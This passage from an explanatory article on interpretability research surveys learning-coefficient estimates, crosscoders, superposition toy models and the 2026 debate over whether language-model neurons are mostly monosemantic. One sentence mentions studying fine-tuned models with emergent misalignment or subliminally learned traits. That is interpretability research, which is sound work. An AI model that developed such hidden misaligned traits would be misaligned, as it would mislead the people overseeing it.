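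The choice of settings can change the estimate a lot. For the loss w², the estimate is nβ / (2nβ + γ). This equals the correct value, ½, when γ is zero, but falls to ¼ when γ is 2nβ, which is the correct value for the much flatter loss w⁴. A jump in the estimate during training is therefore more convincing if it also appears under different settings.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether such estimates add anything to the ordinary curvature of the loss. Near a trained network, any such estimate is a function of that curvature plus some corrections, so researchers have to compute both to find out. They also rarely have an independently identified mechanism in a pretrained language model to check the result against.

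### Following features across checkpoints

Another approach is to look for features in checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. One way to do this is to train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint and match up the dictionaries. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that this matching is error-prone, because dictionaries trained from different random starts learn partly different features. A feature could seem to appear halfway through training only because the earlier dictionary didn't include it.

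A crosscoder avoids the need to match features between checkpoints by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. Each feature keeps its identity but has a separate direction at each checkpoint, and the length of that direction shows how strongly the feature is present. If a feature's lengths at four successive checkpoints were 0.02, 0.05, 0.9 and 1.1, it would have formed mainly between the second and the third. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders on a model's activations to track how it comes to represent linguistic features during pretraining. *Learning to Read Out* applies the idea to the final matrix that turns activations into token scores. There, the length of a feature's direction determines how far the feature moves its tokens' scores, so a change in length also changes the model's output.

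*Learning to Read Out* uses a shared dictionary that gives each token one code for all checkpoints, with a gate that can switch features off at some of them. But if a feature gradually came to cover different tokens, the dictionary might split it in two, and one feature would then seem to disappear as another appeared.

Tracking a feature's growth also doesn't show why training strengthened it. A previous-token head, for example, grows only because a component in a later layer has begun to use its output, but its growth would look the same if it had been useful from the start. Singh and colleagues could distinguish such cases by clamping one part while the rest learned, but they already knew which parts to clamp.

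## Are the resulting networks orderly or tangled inside?

Researchers could work out the addition network and the induction circuit partly because the networks were small and the tasks simple. They disagree about whether large networks also consist of parts that a person could name. The debate began with a network's individual units, often called neurons. In InceptionV1, an image network from 2014, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic, and by 2023 most neurons in language models appeared to be polysemantic. If training really does combine unrelated things in single neurons, listing what each neuron responds to won't explain much about how the network works.

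### Why sharing a neuron can pay

The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. Elhage and colleagues studied it in 2022 with toy networks that squeeze a list of features into fewer hidden values and then try to restore the list. The smallest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and one hidden value:

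h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,
restored x₁ = ReLU(w₁h), restored x₂ = ReLU(w₂h).

Each feature is 1 when present and 0 otherwise. The network could use h only for the first feature, with weights of 1 and 0, and output a constant for the second. Or the two features could share h, with weights of 1 and −1. Then h is 1 if only the first feature is present and −1 if only the second is, and the network restores the list perfectly in both cases. It fails only when both features are present, because h is then 0 and both are lost.

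If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the average squared error is p(1 − p) with a reserved value and 2p² with a shared one. Sharing doubles the error when p is 0.5, from 0.25 to 0.5, but cuts it to about a fiftieth when p is 0.01, from 0.0099 to 0.0002.

Gradient descent can find the shared solution without comparing the two solutions. Suppose w₁ is already 1 and w₂ is −0.1. On an example with only the second feature, the slope of the squared error for w₂ is 0.396, which pushes w₂ further below zero, towards sharing. On an example with both features, the slope is −0.2, which pushes it back. When p is 0.01, examples with only the second feature are 99 times as common as examples with both, so the total push towards sharing is almost 200 times as strong as the push back. The calculation depends on how often the features occur together, but not on whether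 they are otherwise related.

With more neurons, the arrangements get more elaborate. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an introduction for general readers, shows how two neurons can represent five concepts as the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so when one concept is active at strength 1, the reading for its neighbour is 0.31 when it should be 0. The network can ignore readings up to 0.31. But if the two concepts on either side of a third are active together, their readings are only 0.19 each and the third's is 0.62, so the network would detect only the absent concept. As in the smaller case, this matters little if the two rarely occur together.

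If large networks work like this, researchers can't understand them by studying neurons one at a time, and first have to separate the features with something like a sparse autoencoder. But *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* treats superposition as only one explanation for polysemantic neurons, and either can occur without much of the other. For example, two neurons could represent "cow" as (1, 1) and "sonnet" as (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, but this isn't superposition because there are only two features and they don't interfere.

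Even if every neuron in a network had exactly one meaning, the neurons' outputs could still overlap. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons in its feed-forward layers, and each adds a fixed list of 1,600 numbers, scaled by its activation, to a running total that later layers use. Each list is a direction in a 1,600-dimensional space, and at most 1,600 directions in that space can all be at right angles to each other.

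### Neurons that branch as they grow

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, he argues that he and others misread the evidence. He claims that a network's own neurons are mostly legible and that researchers can study them directly.

After looking again at the images that activated the cat-and-car neuron, Cammarata concluded that it detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, and round shapes push its activation the other way. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It also reports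 that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

The 2020 paper also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if stored there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination back out and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind. This weakens the original evidence for superposition but doesn't show that superposition is rare elsewhere.

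He blames InceptionV1's messy final layers on its design. When he trained a version with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car. Under superposition, one would instead expect more neurons that mix unrelated things, because smaller networks have less room.

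He explains most of the remaining odd neurons by what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts with one job and gains related ones during training. In one language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, although each extension was a small step from the one before.

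Backpropagation could easily produce such a sequence. Suppose the neuron's output makes words about home repairs more likely, which helps after "diy" and would also help after "do it yourself". If the neuron is even slightly active on the second phrase, the update strengthens its connections from whatever else was active there. Cammarata says the pattern holds wherever he has watched neurons grow, but one would need saved versions of a network from during training to check that a neuron really developed this way, since a plausible history can be made up from its final state.

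### What counts as one job

Cammarata's most quoted figure, from a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B, is an estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A neuron in this model can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and each side counts as a separate pole, so 90% is not a share of neurons. If a neuron's two poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and the two jobs could still be different.

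The 90% measures something different from the 1.7% in Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI, though news reports put the two figures side by side. In that project, in 2023, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of about 307,000 GPT-2 neurons, and only 5,203 of them (1.7%) had an explanation that captured more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata has since studied GPT-2 again with newer tools and a different standard.

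| Model and year of audit | What counted as a success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | A short explanation captures over half the variation in activation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | One main meaning, in a random sample of 500 neurons | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | One main job for a neuron pole | About 90% |

The first two rows use the same model, so the network can't have become cleaner between them. Better tools may account for some of the rise, but the standard has also changed. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that 1.7% and 90% are not like-for-like figures.

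Whether a neuron counts as explained can depend on how the standard treats weak activations. Suppose that in every thousand tokens, a neuron activates at 10 on the word "Titanic", which appears once, and at 1 on 200 other tokens with no obvious pattern. An explanation that predicts the "Titanic" activation perfectly, and predicts the average activation for every other token, captures about 37% of the variation. The neuron fails the 2023 standard, although its strongest response has a single clear meaning.

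Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the share depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. His Titanic neuron, for example, also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. When he considered only strong activations, in small samples, he found about 97% free of arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall figure because early readers wanted one, but he warns against relying on it too much.

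According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him. People can disagree about the "iy" neuron because it has one meaning if a shared history is enough to unite "iy" and "do it yourself", but at least two if a person must be able to recognise the meaning in every case.

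A clever enough reader can also find a theme in almost any list. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account of the essay, imagines a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that it might detect things made in Italy. That might be right for a real neuron, but a reader could find a similar explanation for a random mixture. Some of Cammarata's cases are more convincing because someone could have proved them wrong. In one frontier model, a neuron that mostly responded to "pr" also responded to encoded web addresses and Bengali text. Decoding the addresses revealed more "pr" words.

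Other critics doubt how much would follow even if the labels were right. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to Hindustan Times, he worries that a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when it is active together with one for socks, which labels for single neurons wouldn't reveal. Cammarata accepts that it is unclear how much such combinations matter.

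### Testing neurons by what they do

Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) on 10 November as a technical companion to the essay. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and put less weight on whether the texts that activate a neuron look alike. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases into "modes", each with its own computational role. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. The researchers say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

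They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the model's expert layers, on every run, raised the loss by only 2.9%. This gives some support to Cammarata's focus on strong activations. However, a small rise in average loss could hide a large effect on a rare task, where a neuron's weak activations might matter.

To test their descriptions, the team gave them to a language model and asked it to make predictions. It could tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a neuron for Colorado is easy to recognise among passages that mostly don't mention the place. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary passages, and the neuron fired in one passage in a thousand, there would be about 50 false alarms for every real case. Two other tests were harder:

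- The team disabled neurons and replaced their strong activations with values predicted from the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that was possible to repair.
- Using the descriptions, a language model wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second result is good evidence that a description captures what drives a neuron's strongest activations, but it doesn't show that the description covers everything the neuron responds to.

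All of this comes from Goodfire, and Cammarata is one of the paper's authors, so work by other groups is important. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written for a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron makes the word "John" more likely in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases, though someone who looked only at the prompts would call it polysemantic. An existing automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

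Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to follow what one neuron passes to another. Facts were less tidy, since it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get one wrong, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

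Circuits can be small when measured in neurons. Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons carried out separate steps, such as identifying the state, and changing a group's activations changed the answer. Researchers had often assumed they needed a sparse autoencoder to find circuits this small.

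Readable neurons also have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked out neurons that detect harmful text. These did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons changed a model's behaviour about as well as steering methods that need training. They also compared fine-tuned models, including ones with emergent misalignment or subliminally learned traits, with their originals, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training.

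### Order and disorder across neurons

A network can have readable neurons and still contain structure that no single neuron shows. Researchers had always found the early layers of InceptionV1 the clearest part of the network. These layers have well-known neurons that each detect curves at a particular orientation, but some orientations are missing. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to these layers and found additional curve detectors that fill some of the gaps. The network was detecting those orientations with combinations of neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

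Evidence from sparse autoencoders needs a control, because they also find interpretable-looking features in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. Standard automated scores rate these features about as highly as those from trained models. One likely reason is that the text already has structure. Every "cow" enters the network as the same list of numbers, which differs from the list for "horse". Random layers scramble both lists but usually leave them different, so an autoencoder can still find a "cow" feature. Some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation, but a good average score doesn't show which ones.

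Gorton's result is less open to this doubt than most, since the new detectors complete a family already known from neurons. Audits of neurons also avoid part of the problem, because the network, not an autoencoder, determines which units are examined. But a language model that writes descriptions might produce equally convincing ones for neurons with random weights. Tigges and colleagues included random directions among their comparisons for this kind of reason, and any estimate of how many neurons have one job should include a similar baseline.

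Networks can also be orderly in how they arrange related concepts. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects examples in which related concepts lie on curves in a model's activations. The days of the week and the months form loops, and the years of history form a smooth line. The circle in the addition network is a simple case. A neuron that responds to Tuesday and, more weakly, to Monday and Wednesday may have one clear function, but a person would have to look at several neurons together to discover the loop.

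The strongest evidence that gradient descent can produce tangled networks comes from very small ones. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) compared networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it at every position produces an image. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked images they liked and a program bred altered versions of the networks behind them. Kumar and colleagues trained the others with SGD to reproduce those images.

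The team could also draw each unit's activation as an image, which let them see everything the networks computed. In the evolved network for a skull, many units showed recognisable parts of a symmetrical face, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. The SGD network drew nearly the same skull, but its units showed irregular patches, and changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that made no sense for a face. Kumar and colleagues call such a representation fractured because the network builds one concept several times in separate places, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others.

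This comparison proves that a network's behaviour doesn't determine how orderly it is inside, but it is weaker evidence about what SGD does in general. Each SGD network was trained on one fixed picture, so nothing in its task rewarded a representation that could also draw other faces. The evolved networks developed through a long series of different images that people found interesting, with no target picture. Either the learning rule or that history could explain the difference, and a language model's varied training text has something in common with both cases.

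Kumar's result is also compatible with much of Cammarata's. A network that draws a face with one neuron for the left eye and an unconnected neuron for the right would look orderly if we examined its neurons one at a time, because each has a single function. The network would still be fractured, because it has no shared representation of an eye, so widening one eye would not change the other.

### Grouping by what lowers the loss

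The "John" neuron shows why one neuron can respond to kinds of text that have little in common. Its output makes one word more likely, which lowers the loss whether the text is about passwords or the Gospels. A hidden unit's error signal reflects only how its activity affects the loss, so updates can strengthen the neuron's response to both.

Cammarata's view implies that such grouping usually produces neurons people can understand, because inputs that call for the same output tend to have something in common. On the superposition view, features can share a neuron just because they rarely occur together, so the grouping reveals little about either one. Gradient descent could produce both kinds of grouping. In the toy network, one slope pushed the two features to share a neuron and another pushed them apart, and only their relative frequency decided the outcome. How often each kind occurs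 in large models has to be measured, and the studies from late 2026 suggest that unrelated mixtures are much less common among strong activations than researchers believed in 2023.

Neither an orderly network nor a tangled one would show that the optimiser represented the grouping. Like the earlier "green texture", "V shape" is a person's description of what many separate slopes produced, and the training program never needed it. A tangled network also wouldn't show that the credit was wrong. In the toy example, sharing a hidden value between two rare features was the better solution, and every slope that led there was correct.
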